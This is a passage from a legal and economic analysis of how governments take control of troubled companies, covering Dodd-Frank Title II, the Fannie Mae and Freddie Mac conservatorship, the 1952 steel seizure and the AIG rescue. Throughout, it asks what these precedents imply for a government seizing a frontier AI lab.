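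The FDIC normally has five years to repay what it borrows from the Treasury. If the company's assets don't cover the debt, the FDIC must first recover the excess from creditors who were paid more than their share, and then charge large financial companies. According to the U.S. Code, the final section of Title II requires the liquidation of every company that enters the process and states that taxpayers shall bear no losses. That promise is not guaranteed to hold, because the FDIC would be charging other financial companies during or just after a crisis.

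The receivership ends after three years. The FDIC can extend it by one year by certifying to Congress that this is necessary, and by a second year if the Treasury Secretary agrees. After that, only unfinished litigation can keep it open. A bridge company has the same time limits as a bridge bank. The Secretary must send congressional leaders the reasons for the takeover within 24 hours of the FDIC's appointment as receiver, and the FDIC must publish a report within 60 days and update it at least every quarter. These reports come too late to stop a wrongful seizure, but they would make it hard to keep control of a company quietly.

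### Single point of entry

A large banking group may have thousands of subsidiaries in dozens of countries. If each went into its own insolvency, courts around the world would compete for the group's assets, as they did with Lehman. Under its "single point of entry" plan, the FDIC would put only the parent company into receivership and keep the subsidiaries open. A bridge company controlled by the FDIC would take ownership of the group's operating businesses, as Martin Gruenberg, then the agency's chairman, explained in remarks reported by Dodd Frank Update.

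For example, suppose a group's subsidiaries have $1,000 billion of assets and owe $900 billion to depositors, trading partners and other outsiders. The remaining $100 billion belongs to the parent, which paid for its stake with $70 billion of long-term bonds and $30 billion from shareholders. The subsidiaries then lose $40 billion on bad loans.

| Parent company, $ billion | Before the loss | After the loss | Bridge company |
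|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in the subsidiaries | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Bonds owed | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Equity (assets minus debts) | 30 | −10 | 60 |

The parent now owes $10 billion more than it owns. The FDIC moves the parent's stake in the subsidiaries to the bridge company and leaves the bonds and shares in the receivership. The bridge company starts with $60 billion of equity and no bonds. Later the FDIC can give the bondholders shares and new bonds in the reorganized group, worth $60 billion in all if the valuation is right. Of the $40 billion loss, the shareholders have borne $30 billion, their entire stake, and the bondholders $10 billion. Depositors and trading partners keep dealing with the same subsidiaries.

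This works only if the parent has issued enough long-term debt to absorb the loss, and the Federal Reserve requires the largest US banking groups to do so. It also depends on reading "liquidation" broadly, because the FDIC would close the parent, a legal shell, while the business that customers deal with carried on.

The banking-law scholar Arthur Wilmarth, writing in *American Banker*, objects that cancelling debt does not bring in cash. In the example, the bondholders handed over their $70 billion years ago, and the group has already lent it out. Writing off the bonds makes the bridge company solvent, but it still has to find $50 billion if depositors want to withdraw that much on Monday. The Orderly Liquidation Fund is empty because, as Wilmarth recounts, large banks defeated proposals to make them pay into it in advance. He thinks officials will avoid asking the Treasury for a huge loan,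 since voters would see it as another bailout.

The FDIC had answered the accounting point before Wilmarth wrote. Its 2013 strategy treated the shortage of capital and the shortage of cash as separate problems. Cancelling the bonds addresses the shortage of capital. The FDIC expected the bridge company to raise cash from private lenders, who should be willing to lend to a group with a clean balance sheet, and to use the Treasury's money only if they refused. The law lets the FDIC lend to the company or guarantee its debts, with high priority for repayment.

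Whether that would be enough depends on how fast creditors run. In the example, the FDIC could borrow $100 billion in the first month, about 11 per cent of what the subsidiaries owe to outsiders. SVB's customers asked for nearly a quarter of their deposits in one day. A large group's debts are more varied than SVB's, and creditors cannot call in many of them overnight. Its bank subsidiaries would be open and solvent, so they could also borrow from the Federal Reserve against good collateral. The cash problem therefore looks serious but manageable. Wilmarth's political argument is more worrying, because a legal right to borrow is of little use if nobody in office wants to exercise it.

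The FDIC again set out its plans for resolving the giant banking groups known as global systemically important banks (GSIBs) in its *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024). Reactions differed. Debevoise titled its commentary *FDIC Report Expresses Confidence in GSIB Resolution* (2024), while Federal Financial Analytics titled its own *FDIC Plan to Resolve GSIBs Fails to Answer Many Key Questions* (2024). According to ABA Banking Journal (2024), Gruenberg said that until the FDIC had carried out such a resolution, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done".

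### Living wills

After Lehman failed, its administrators had to work out how the group fitted together. Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act tries to prevent a repeat by making large financial groups write "living wills", plans for their own failure. The rule covers banking groups with more than $250 billion in assets, some smaller ones, and any other financial company that the government has placed under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Freshfields (2024) calls Title I the centrepiece of the American system for handling large failures.

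A living will has to show how the company could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly and without wider damage. It lists the group's legal entities and critical operations, the services they share, and the cash each would need. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review it. If they jointly decide that the plan isn't credible and the company fails to fix it, they can require the company to hold more capital or restrict its growth, and eventually order it to sell businesses.

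The agencies have used these powers. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banking groups, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Wells Fargo failed to correct its plan that year, and the agencies temporarily barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank subsidiaries. More recently, Wilmarth notes, they found shortcomings in the plans of four of the five largest banks. Findings like these show regulators the problems while there is time to fix them, though a critic can also read them as proof that the banks are still too complicated to close.

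The FDIC has a separate planning rule for insured banks. Under a version that took effect in October 2024, banks belonging to the largest US groups had to file full plans every two years, with smaller updates in between in some cases, according to JD Supra. These plans prepare the FDIC to run a bank receivership, whereas living wills under Title I assume bankruptcy. Both contain information that would also be useful to a receiver under Title II.

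Living wills may be the easiest part of this system to copy elsewhere, because a government can demand a plan without the power to seize the company.

### Sixteen years without a case

No Treasury Secretary is publicly known to have used Title II. The best opportunity came in March 2023, when officials let Silicon Valley Bank's parent company file for bankruptcy instead.

Wilmarth considers this a costly mistake. A Title II receivership of the parent would have given the FDIC control of its securities and venture capital businesses, which it could have sold. The FDIC would also have avoided a fight over $1.9 billion that the parent had deposited at the bank and was trying to reclaim. He suspects the Treasury wanted to avoid new borrowing while Congress was arguing over the federal debt ceiling.

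That is a guess about motives, and there is a simpler explanation. The danger on the weekend of 11 March lay in the bank's uninsured deposits, but Title II cannot be used on an insured bank, and the FDIC already controlled this one. To use Title II on the parent company, officials would have had to find that its failure threatened the financial system even though it no longer had its bank, which would have been difficult to argue. Signature Bank and First Republic, which also failed that spring, had no parent companies, so Title II was not an option for them. For this reason, Wilmarth wants Congress to extend Title II to large banks.

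The choice does show that officials under pressure prefer to avoid imposing losses on creditors. The systemic-risk exception was no easier to invoke than Title II, since it needed the same approvals, but it let them protect depositors, whereas Title II would have required them to impose losses on creditors. Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, argues that the agencies went against the intent of Congress, which had made clear that it did not want guarantees this broad without its approval. Swiss officials faced a similar decision over Credit Suisse the same month. Wilmarth writes that they had a plan to write off its bondholders' claims but arranged a takeover by UBS instead because they feared a panic.

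### Would the law reach an AI lab?

Title II does not cover an ordinary AI developer, because the developer is not a "financial company." Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a financial company must be organized under American law. It must also be a bank holding company (a company that controls a bank), a non-bank financial company that the Federal Reserve supervises, a company "predominantly engaged" in financial activities, or a subsidiary of one of these that is itself predominantly engaged in finance.

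"Predominantly" means that at least 85 per cent of the company's consolidated revenue comes from financial activities. An imaginary lab with $40 billion of revenue might earn $39 billion from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use its models, and $1 billion from processing payments. Only the payments business is financial, so the lab's share is 2.5 per cent, and it would need at least $34 billion from finance to meet the test. Software sales to banks would not count towards that total, because the lab's own activity is still selling software.

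The government could not get around this by putting the lab under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a council of regulators, can designate a non-bank company for supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes its chair, the Treasury Secretary. But the company must already be predominantly financial by revenue or assets. According to PolicyRisk, an anti-evasion rule lets the council have the Federal Reserve supervise a company's financial activities and require the company to move them into a separate holding company. For the imaginary lab, that would cover the payments business but not the models.

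A lab that bought control of a bank would normally become a bank holding company. It would then meet the definition however little of its revenue came from finance, because the 85 per cent test does not apply to bank holding companies. This is unlikely to happen, because federal law generally stops bank holding companies from running unrelated businesses, so the lab would have to give up either the bank or most of its work as a lab.

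Congress could amend the definition of "financial company" to include AI labs with one sentence, but a profitable lab would still not be in default, however dangerous its model or reckless its managers. If the FDIC did take over, it would have to liquidate the company. It would have no instructions about what to do with the model, which a liquidator would normally sell.

A lab that had borrowed heavily to build data centres and could not repay its lenders would fit the authority much better. If those lenders included large banks and insurers, its default could threaten financial stability, and the Secretary might be able to make every required finding except that the lab meets the definition of a financial company. Under current law, that lab would go into ordinary bankruptcy, as Lehman did.

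## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: a conservatorship without a fixed end

On 6 September 2008, nine days before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US government placed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which finance a large share of American mortgages, into conservatorship. It acted under a law that President George W. Bush had signed less than six weeks earlier. A conservator's task is to restore a company and hand it back, but the government still controls both companies more than eighteen years later.

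### What the two companies do

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from banks and other lenders, combine them into securities, and sell those to investors with a guarantee. They don't lend to home buyers themselves. Suppose a bank lends a family $300,000 for thirty years and sells the loan to Fannie Mae a few weeks later. The bank gets its cash back and can lend to another family. Fannie Mae pools the loan with thousands of others, sells investors a share in the monthly payments, and promises to pay them if the borrowers don't. It charges a small fee for that promise.

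Congress created Fannie Mae in 1938 and Freddie Mac in 1970, but private shareholders own them. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the leading judgment on the conservatorship, their mortgage portfolios were worth about $5 trillion by 2007, almost half of the national market. When house prices fell, the companies lost more in 2008 than they had earned in the previous 37 years combined. They were still solvent, but many people feared they would default. If they had stopped buying mortgages, lenders would have had much less cash for new loans during the housing crash.

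### Twelve grounds and one weekend

The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of July 2008 created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), led by a single director. It also let the Treasury buy shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac until the end of 2009.

The FHFA's takeover powers closely resemble the FDIC's. Its director can appoint the agency as conservator or receiver on any of twelve grounds listed in the U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*. Most of these, including insolvency and the consent of the board, are also grounds for taking over a bank. The same grounds apply to conservatorship and receivership, so the director can usually choose either. But the director must put a company into receivership if its debts have exceeded its assets for 60 days, or if it has generally failed to pay its debts for that long.

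On Friday 5 September, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, FHFA director James Lockhart and Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke told the two chief executives that the government intended to take over. The boards could consent, or the FHFA would act without them. Both boards consented on Saturday.

The boards had good reasons to consent. Like bank law, the Act protects directors from lawsuits if they consent in good faith, while a board that refused would have had to fight its own regulator in court as investors fled. The government also needed consent, or at least found it very convenient. The companies' reported capital still met the legal minimum, so a contested seizure would have rested on forecasts of losses and judgments about how sound the companies were. For consent, the statute requires only a board resolution and has no test of how freely the board agreed. Consent also made a lawsuit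 against the appointment unlikely, since only the company may bring one, within 30 days, and its board had just agreed.

The FHFA immediately acquired the powers of the companies' directors, officers and shareholders, as the FDIC does at a bank. It replaced both chief executives and appointed new directors, who ran the businesses under its authority. The companies kept their names and went on buying mortgages.

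Their shares also survived because this was a conservatorship and not a receivership, and anyone could still buy and sell them. Shareholders brought nearly every later lawsuit.

### The Treasury's terms

The FHFA signed a funding agreement with the Treasury on behalf of each company. The Treasury promised up to $100 billion per company, and later raised the limit twice. In return, it received from each company a million senior preferred shares, which ranked ahead of all other stock, and warrants to buy 79.9 per cent of the common stock at a nominal price. Without the Treasury's consent, the companies could not pay dividends to anyone else or leave conservatorship, except to enter receivership.

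The senior shares carried a "liquidation preference", the amount the Treasury must receive before other shareholders get anything if the company closes. This amount rose by a dollar for every dollar the company drew. Each company owed the Treasury a yearly dividend of 10 per cent of the preference, or 12 per cent if it added the dividend to the preference instead of paying cash.

These terms worked badly for a company with low earnings. Suppose the preference is $100 billion and the company owes a dividend of $10 billion a year but earns only $6 billion. It draws the other $4 billion from the Treasury and returns it as part of the dividend. The preference is now $104 billion, and next year's dividend is $10.4 billion. The companies did this repeatedly, and by the summer of 2012 they had drawn about $187 billion. The preference was about $189 billion, which meant a yearly dividend of about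 $19 billion.

On 17 August 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10 per cent dividend with what lawyers call the "net worth sweep". Every quarter from 2013, each company would pay all its net worth (its assets minus its debts) above a small reserve. If it had nothing above the reserve, it would pay nothing. This ended the circular borrowing, but it also stopped the companies from building up capital in good years.

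The new formula's effect on everyone else shows in its first year, 2013. The D.C. Circuit's July 2026 judgment in *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* gives both dividend figures for that year.

| 2013, $ billion | Under the 10 per cent dividend | Under the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the Treasury | 19 | 130 |
| Kept by the companies from the same $130 billion | 111 | 0 |
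| Treasury's liquidation preference afterwards | about 189 | about 189 |

Even without the sweep, the other shareholders would not have received the $111 billion that year. The Treasury could block their dividends, and in a liquidation its own claim would have absorbed the whole amount. But the companies would have kept the money as capital, and with enough capital they might eventually have left conservatorship and paid dividends again. Under the sweep they couldn't do either, however much they earned.

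A dividend is a return on an investment, so paying one does not reduce the sum invested. The Treasury received more than two-thirds of its outlay in a single year but was still owed the full amount. The shareholders later asked the courts to count the sweep payments as repayment. If the extra $111 billion had counted as repayment, the preference would have fallen to about $78 billion by the end of 2013.

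The year 2013 was exceptional because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both recorded future tax savings as an asset, as companies can when they expect to be profitable. This raised their net worth by tens of billions of dollars at once. *Despite constitutional violation, court rejects broad relief for shareholders of mortgage giants* (Howe, 2021) puts the payments under the sweep at about $200 billion, at least $124 billion more than the old formula required. Those figures cover four years, so 2013 accounts for nearly all of the difference. The D.C. Circuit put the gap at $151.2 billion by the end of 2022.

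### Why the Supreme Court let the sweep stand

The shareholders argued that a conservator must preserve a company's assets, and that giving away its whole net worth every quarter did the opposite. In *Collins v. Yellen*, all nine justices joined the part of the opinion rejecting this claim.

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on a provision of the Act that lets the FHFA, as conservator, take any authorized action that it determines is in the best interests of the company "or the Agency". The Court read the agency's interests to include those of the public it serves. An FHFA conservator may therefore rehabilitate a company in a way that is not best for the company. By 2012 the companies had been using up the Treasury's funding commitment to pay the dividends they owed the Treasury. If that had continued, too little might have been left to support them in another crisis. The sweep removed that risk,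 so the FHFA could reasonably have thought that the sweep served people who depend on a stable mortgage market.

The shareholders had three replies. First, they said the companies were about to become profitable, so the danger was already passing. The Court answered that such forecasts were speculative and that the FHFA could prefer the safer course. Second, they said the companies could have added the dividend to the preference instead of paying cash. The Court answered that this would only postpone the debt. Third, they called the sweep a disguised liquidation, which only a receiver may carry out. The Court pointed out that the companies were still operating at full strength, and that Fannie Mae alone had issued over $1.5 trillion of mortgage securities.

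The Act forbids any court to "restrain or affect" the FHFA's exercise of its powers as conservator, so the lawsuit was over once the Court found that the sweep lay within those powers. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Court was not deciding whether the sweep was "the best, or even a particularly good, business decision". The bar does not protect an agency that acts outside its powers, but few actions fall outside powers that extend to whatever the agency reasonably believes is good for the public.

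The shareholders won on a different point. Congress had allowed the President to remove the FHFA's director only "for cause", to keep the agency independent. A majority held that this violated the separation of powers, because a single official with executive power must answer to an elected President. It rejected the argument, made by the court-appointed lawyer defending the restriction, that a conservator merely takes the place of a private company and exercises no executive power. It noted that the FHFA interprets an Act of Congress, issues subpoenas, puts companies into conservatorship and appoints itself to run them, and can place the public's interests above the company's. The same reasoning would apply if a custodian led by one person took control of a frontier lab.

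The shareholders won on this point but received no money at the time. The Court refused to undo the sweep because the directors had been validly in office, and it left the lower courts to decide whether the restriction had caused any loss. Howe reports that within an hour of the ruling, a White House official said President Biden would replace the FHFA's director, Mark Calabria, a Trump appointee.

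### A jury's verdict and its limits

One claim from the lawsuits filed in 2013 did reach a jury. American contract law reads a duty of good faith into every contract. One side breaks that duty if it uses its discretion arbitrarily or unreasonably to deprive the other of what both expected. A share is a kind of contract with the company, so the shareholders argued that the FHFA, which controlled the companies, had broken the duty by eliminating any chance of a dividend.

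The first trial, in 2022, ended without a verdict. Jurors at the second, in 2023, heard that two weeks before the sweep, the FHFA and the Treasury had received a report showing that the companies' latest quarterly profits exceeded the 10 per cent dividend. According to the evidence, the agencies then made a "renewed push" for the change. The jury awarded $612.4 million, based on a $1.6 billion fall in the market value of the shares on the day of the announcement. Interest brought the judgment to $812 million.

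The D.C. Circuit upheld the jury's verdict on 24 July 2026. The FHFA argued that *Collins* had settled the matter, but the judges held that a lawful act can still break a contract. The Supreme Court had considered whether the sweep was within the agency's powers, while the jury considered whether shareholders could reasonably have expected it. The judges also held that damages do not "restrain" a conservator, since the FHFA can pay them and carry on. Some shareholders wanted $48 billion, as restitution of what they had paid for their shares or, failing that, as compensation for relying on the contract. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026) explains that the court refused restitution because it would interfere with the conservator's authority.

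The judgment equals about half a per cent of the extra $151.2 billion that the Treasury received. The remedy may also work only once. The shareholders won because nobody had seen a sweep before. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that if the FHFA now sold new shares and then imposed another sweep, the buyers could not claim to be surprised.

Constitutional claims for compensation have been less successful. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Two shareholders claimed that the sweep was such a taking, but another appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim in August 2025, according to Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025).

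### Where the conservatorship stands in late 2026

The companies now keep their profits as capital instead of paying the Treasury a cash dividend, and the Treasury's liquidation preference rises by the same amount. If a company earns $5 billion, its capital grows by $5 billion, but so does the amount it would owe the Treasury if it closed, so other shareholders are no better off. According to Financial Express' *Michael Burry shifts Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac bets* (2026), the investor Michael Burry puts the preference at about $388 billion, roughly twice what the companies drew from the Treasury. He thinks the government could convert the preference into common stock, which he estimates would cut existing common shareholders' stake by at least 90 per cent.

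When President Trump returned to office in 2025, investors hoped he would release the companies. Wolak (2026), in *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*, reported in June that Trump was still considering selling shares to the public. Martinez (2026), in *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*, reported the same month that FHFA director Bill Pulte was preparing to also become acting head of national intelligence, and that analysts expected this to cause further delay.

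In October the D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the shareholders' case with all its judges. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the administration expected to deal with the companies' ownership in 2027 or 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. His priority was to keep mortgage rates from rising relative to the government's borrowing costs. Both stocks had lost about two-thirds of their value since January. By mid-November the trade press was treating the privatization effort as over, with headlines such as *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae* (Pascus, 2026).

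### A profitable rescue and a reason to stay

The takeover worked as an emergency measure. The companies kept buying mortgages through the worst housing crash since the 1930s, and they never defaulted on the securities that banks and foreign governments held in enormous quantities. The Treasury put in about $190 billion, received about $300 billion in cash, and still has the preference and the warrants. Even after allowing for risk, very few rescues have cost taxpayers so little. The cash figures somewhat overstate the government's gain because it also took on the risk of far larger losses, for which a private investor would have charged heavily.

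None of that required the sweep. In August 2012, four years after the seizure, the FHFA could have dealt with the circular borrowing in other ways, for example by capping the dividend at what the companies earned and counting anything above the old 10 per cent as repayment. That would have protected the Treasury's commitment just as well in bad years. The timing that emerged at trial also makes it hard to believe that the agencies thought only about losses. *Three Views of the Administrative State* (Nielson 2021) quotes a remark at the *Collins* argument that summarized the shareholders' complaint as the government having "nationalized" the company. In economic terms that is close to the truth, although private investors still hold the common stock.

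I suspect the conservatorship has continued since 2019 more because officials fear being blamed for higher mortgage rates than because the government wants the money. Bessent's comment suggests this fear. Releasing the companies could push up rates and anger voters, while almost nobody except investors notices another year of conservatorship. The FHFA receives none of the dividends, and since the cash payments stopped, delay has increased the Treasury's claim on paper but brought it no income. The financial interest still makes it harder to leave, because any official who releases the companies must first decide how much of the Treasury's roughly $388 billion claim to give up. Forgiving it would look like a gift to hedge funds, and enforcing it in full would leave little for the private investors whose capital the companies need.

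The removal ruling worsened the conflict of interest. In 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury were at least formally independent of each other. Since 2021 the President has been able to dismiss at will the heads of both the FHFA, which controls the companies, and the Treasury, which profits from them.

A government that took control of a frontier lab could develop a reason to keep it even if it owned no shares. If its agencies came to rely on the lab's models, returning the company would put at risk a service that officials used daily.

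### What the statute left out

In 2008 Congress set a deadline for receivership but not for conservatorship, perhaps because legislators assumed that a conservatorship would be short and end when the company recovered. If the FHFA had put Fannie Mae into receivership, it would have had to create a successor company and wind up that company's affairs within two years, with at most three one-year extensions. Title II of Dodd-Frank, which Congress passed two years later, also limits its receiverships, to three years plus extensions.

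The Act does not define recovery, however. The conservator "may" take the steps necessary to make a company sound and solvent, but no clause requires the FHFA ever to find that it has succeeded, or to return the company when it has. The FHFA must put a company into receivership after 60 days of insolvency, but it can keep a company in conservatorship even after ten years of profit.

Congress also did not separate the custodian from the source of money. The Treasury's power to buy shares expired at the end of 2009, but the 2012 amendment changed the terms of shares the Treasury already held, and the FHFA agreed to it on the companies' behalf. No court, independent valuer or committee of Congress had to approve a deal in which one arm of the government gave another the companies' future profits. Dodd-Frank's rule that the FDIC may not take shares in a company it liquidates would not have prevented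 this, because the shareholder was the Treasury.

The company also has only 30 days after the appointment to challenge it in court. After that, no one can ask a judge whether the grounds still exist. By then the conservator holds the company's legal rights, so the company, which has the strongest interest in ending the conservatorship, cannot sue without the conservator's permission.

Congress also gave up its best means of forcing a review. The FHFA funds itself by charging the companies it regulates, so it does not need Congress to vote on its funding each year. A federal appeals court has upheld this arrangement, ABA Banking Journal reports. This independence is useful in a regulator because Congress cannot cut its funding at the request of the firms it supervises. But when the agency is also a custodian, its control can continue for decades without any legislator voting for it.

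A fixed deadline would also have been dangerous. If the conservatorship had expired in 2010, the companies would have returned to private control while still losing money, or gone into receivership in a market with no buyers. A safer rule would let control lapse after two or three years unless Congress voted to renew it, and would state in advance what happens if the vote fails. Under that rule, the FHFA would have had to explain publicly several times by now why two profitable companies still needed a conservator.

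## Control taken outside resolution law: steel mills, AIG and Nexperia

Officials took over Silicon Valley Bank and Fannie Mae under laws Congress had already passed, though the law used for Fannie Mae was only six weeks old. No such law exists for a frontier lab, so a government that wanted control of one quickly would have to improvise, as governments did in three earlier cases. The United States took control of its steel mills by presidential order in 1952 and of the insurer AIG through an emergency loan in 2008. The Netherlands used a Cold War supply law to take control of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. All three cases ended up in court.

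### Steel, 1952: an order without a statute

In the spring of 1952 the United States was fighting in Korea and its steelworkers were about to strike. Their contracts had run out at the end of 1951, but the union had kept them at work for more than three months while a federal board studied the dispute. The board recommended a raise. The companies refused to pay it unless the government, which controlled prices, let them charge more for steel. The union called a strike for just after midnight on 9 April.

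A few hours before the strike deadline, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and run them. Little changed at the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep managing them for the government, and the union called off the strike.

Truman had lawful alternatives. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, he could have asked a court to ban the strike for 80 days, but Congress had passed that act over his veto, and the union had already waited longer than 80 days. Two other statutes let the government take over property or plants in certain cases, but his lawyers admitted that he had not met their conditions. When Congress debated Taft-Hartley, it had voted against giving presidents the power to seize plants in an emergency.

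The companies sued at once. On 30 April a federal judge ordered Sawyer to give the mills back, and an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May and left Sawyer in control of the mills, but forbade him to change the workers' pay in the meantime. This removed much of the reason for the seizure, since the administration had expected to settle the dispute by raising wages itself.

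On 2 June, 55 days after Truman's order, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither allowed this seizure. The government had argued that Truman needed to act to avert a national catastrophe, and a government would probably argue the same about a dangerous AI model. Chief Justice Fred Vinson accepted the government's argument in his dissent and stressed that Truman had reported to Congress immediately.

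The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reasons for their decision. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and William Douglas insisted that a president must always have specific authority to seize private property. The other four gave narrower reasons, and lower courts and presidents' lawyers have since relied mostly on one of those four opinions.

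### Jackson's three categories

Robert Jackson wrote *Fahey v. Mallonee*, the 1947 decision that let regulators seize a savings association before giving it a hearing. His later concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done about them. The table adds a hypothetical seizure of a frontier lab for each category.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | Imaginary example |
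|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action, openly or by implication | Greatest, because it combines the president's own power with everything Congress can delegate | A statute lets the president put a lab into receivership, and the lab meets its conditions |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain, a "zone of twilight" where events may count for more than legal theory | Congress has never dealt with the seizure of labs |
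| Opposed the action, openly or by implication | Weakest, because only the president's own power remains, less whatever Congress controls | Congress permits stop orders but votes down a takeover clause |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category, because Congress had passed three laws on the subject and Truman had followed none of them. A president in that position can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* quotes Jackson's statement that courts must examine such a claim "with caution". Jackson also denied that commanding the army and navy made the president commander of the country's industries.

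Jackson's votes in 1947 and 1952 are consistent. The savings association's managers could read in advance how they might lose control, but nobody had defined the power used against the steel companies. Jackson wrote that the people affected "cannot learn the limit of their rights", as quoted in Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

As attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended President Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft factory during a strike, and Truman's lawyers quoted him to support the steel seizure. Jackson replied that the aircraft maker had binding contracts to supply the military, and that the government claimed no such contracts with the steel companies. A lab that sells models to the Pentagon would be closer to the aircraft maker, although agreeing to supply software is very different from agreeing to a seizure.

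If a president seized a lab tomorrow without relying on a statute, the case would probably start in the zone of twilight. A bill that dies in committee is weak evidence of what Congress wants, but Congress's rejection of a seizure power in 1947 counted because it chose a different remedy in the same law. If Congress authorized stop orders but rejected a takeover clause, it could therefore unintentionally leave the president with less power than if it had done nothing.

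Truman returned the mills on the day of the ruling, and the union walked out. The strike lasted 53 days and hurt arms production, but the war effort did not collapse. The unlawful seizure itself did little lasting damage, because the same managers had run the mills throughout and the companies got them back intact. An unlawful seizure of a frontier lab would be harder to undo. The government held the mills for 55 days, which is plenty of time to copy a model's weights, and a judge who ordered the weights returned could not be sure that the government had kept no copy.

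### AIG, 2008: control in exchange for a loan

AIG, then one of the world's largest insurers, had promised to cover banks' losses on mortgage securities. When house prices and its own credit rating fell, those banks could demand cash as security, and AIG did not have it. By 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, officials believed that AIG would fail within hours and that its failure would cripple the world economy.

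The Federal Reserve had no power to seize an insurer, but the Federal Reserve Act let it lend to almost anyone in an emergency. It offered to lend AIG $85 billion. According to the legal-study site Quimbee's summary of *Starr International Co. v. United States*, the terms were 12 per cent interest and a 79.9 per cent stake in the company for the government. AIG's board accepted that evening. The government forced out the chief executive and chose Edward Liddy, a former head of the insurer Allstate, to replace him. Three trustees later held the voting shares on the Treasury's behalf.

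The government gained roughly the control over AIG that a conservator would have had, in one day and without a takeover law, because AIG's board agreed. Fannie Mae's board had also agreed ten days earlier, but its regulator could have appointed itself conservator anyway. If AIG's directors had refused, the Federal Reserve could only have withheld the loan. This method works on a company that is about to run out of cash, but a profitable lab could turn down the loan.

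The government's intervention in AIG succeeded as a rescue. AIG survived and repaid the government, which sold its last shares in the company in December 2012 and made a total profit of $22.7 billion.

### Unlawful, but no damages

Starr International, a company run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, once owned 12 per cent of AIG. In 2011 it sued the United States on behalf of AIG's shareholders, alleging both a taking and an illegal exaction. A taking under the Fifth Amendment is lawful, but the government must pay the owner "just compensation". An illegal exaction happens when officials take money or property that the law gave them no right to demand, and the usual remedy is to return it.

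In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the government's stake in AIG was an illegal exaction. He held that the Federal Reserve could lend to AIG and charge interest, but that nothing in the Federal Reserve Act let it demand ownership of a borrower. He awarded the shareholders nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would have been worthless.

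Suppose a company owes $150 billion, and its assets would fetch $180 billion in a calm sale but only $100 billion if sold this week. The government lends it enough to avoid the forced sale and takes 80 per cent of the shares.

| $ billion | No rescue | Rescue, no stake taken | Rescue with an 80 per cent stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the assets | 100 | 180 | 180 |
| Creditors receive | 100 | 150 | 150 |
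| Government's shares | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Original shareholders' shares | 0 | 30 | 6 |

The shareholders compared the last two columns and said the government had taken $24 billion from them. Wheeler compared the last column with the first, and by that comparison they were $6 billion better off.

Other financial companies had borrowed from the Federal Reserve that year without giving up their shares, so Starr could reasonably argue that a lawful loan to AIG would have looked like the middle column. Wheeler agreed that the government had treated AIG more harshly than others. But the Federal Reserve had no duty to lend to AIG, and he would not assume it would have offered easier terms. He found the outcome troubling because it lets the government break the law without paying damages whenever a company is desperate enough.

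In 2017 an appeals court threw out Wheeler's finding that the government had acted unlawfully, without deciding whether he was right. It held that the shareholders had no right to bring the claim about the stake because the claim belonged exclusively to AIG, according to Justia's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017). The property-law blog Inverse Condemnation quotes the ruling as calling the shareholders' injuries "merely incidental to injuries to AIG". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

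AIG itself had refused to join the lawsuit, according to the ABA Journal's *Former AIG chief can't contest bailout terms, appeals court rules*. Its board decided this in January 2013, a few weeks after the government had sold its last AIG shares, so no official could have ordered the directors to drop the claim. AIG may still have been reluctant to sue the government because public money had just kept the company alive. Fannie Mae's shareholders faced a related obstacle because the conservator held the company's right to sue.

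### What owners would be paid for

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller on the day of the taking. Courts measure what the owner lost, not what the property is worth to the government. Shares in a company whose debts exceed its assets may still have a small price because the company might recover, but the owners cannot claim compensation for value that the government's rescue created.

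Owners of a healthy company are in a much stronger position. If the state permanently took a solvent lab, it would owe the full market price, or the price of the control shares if it took only those.

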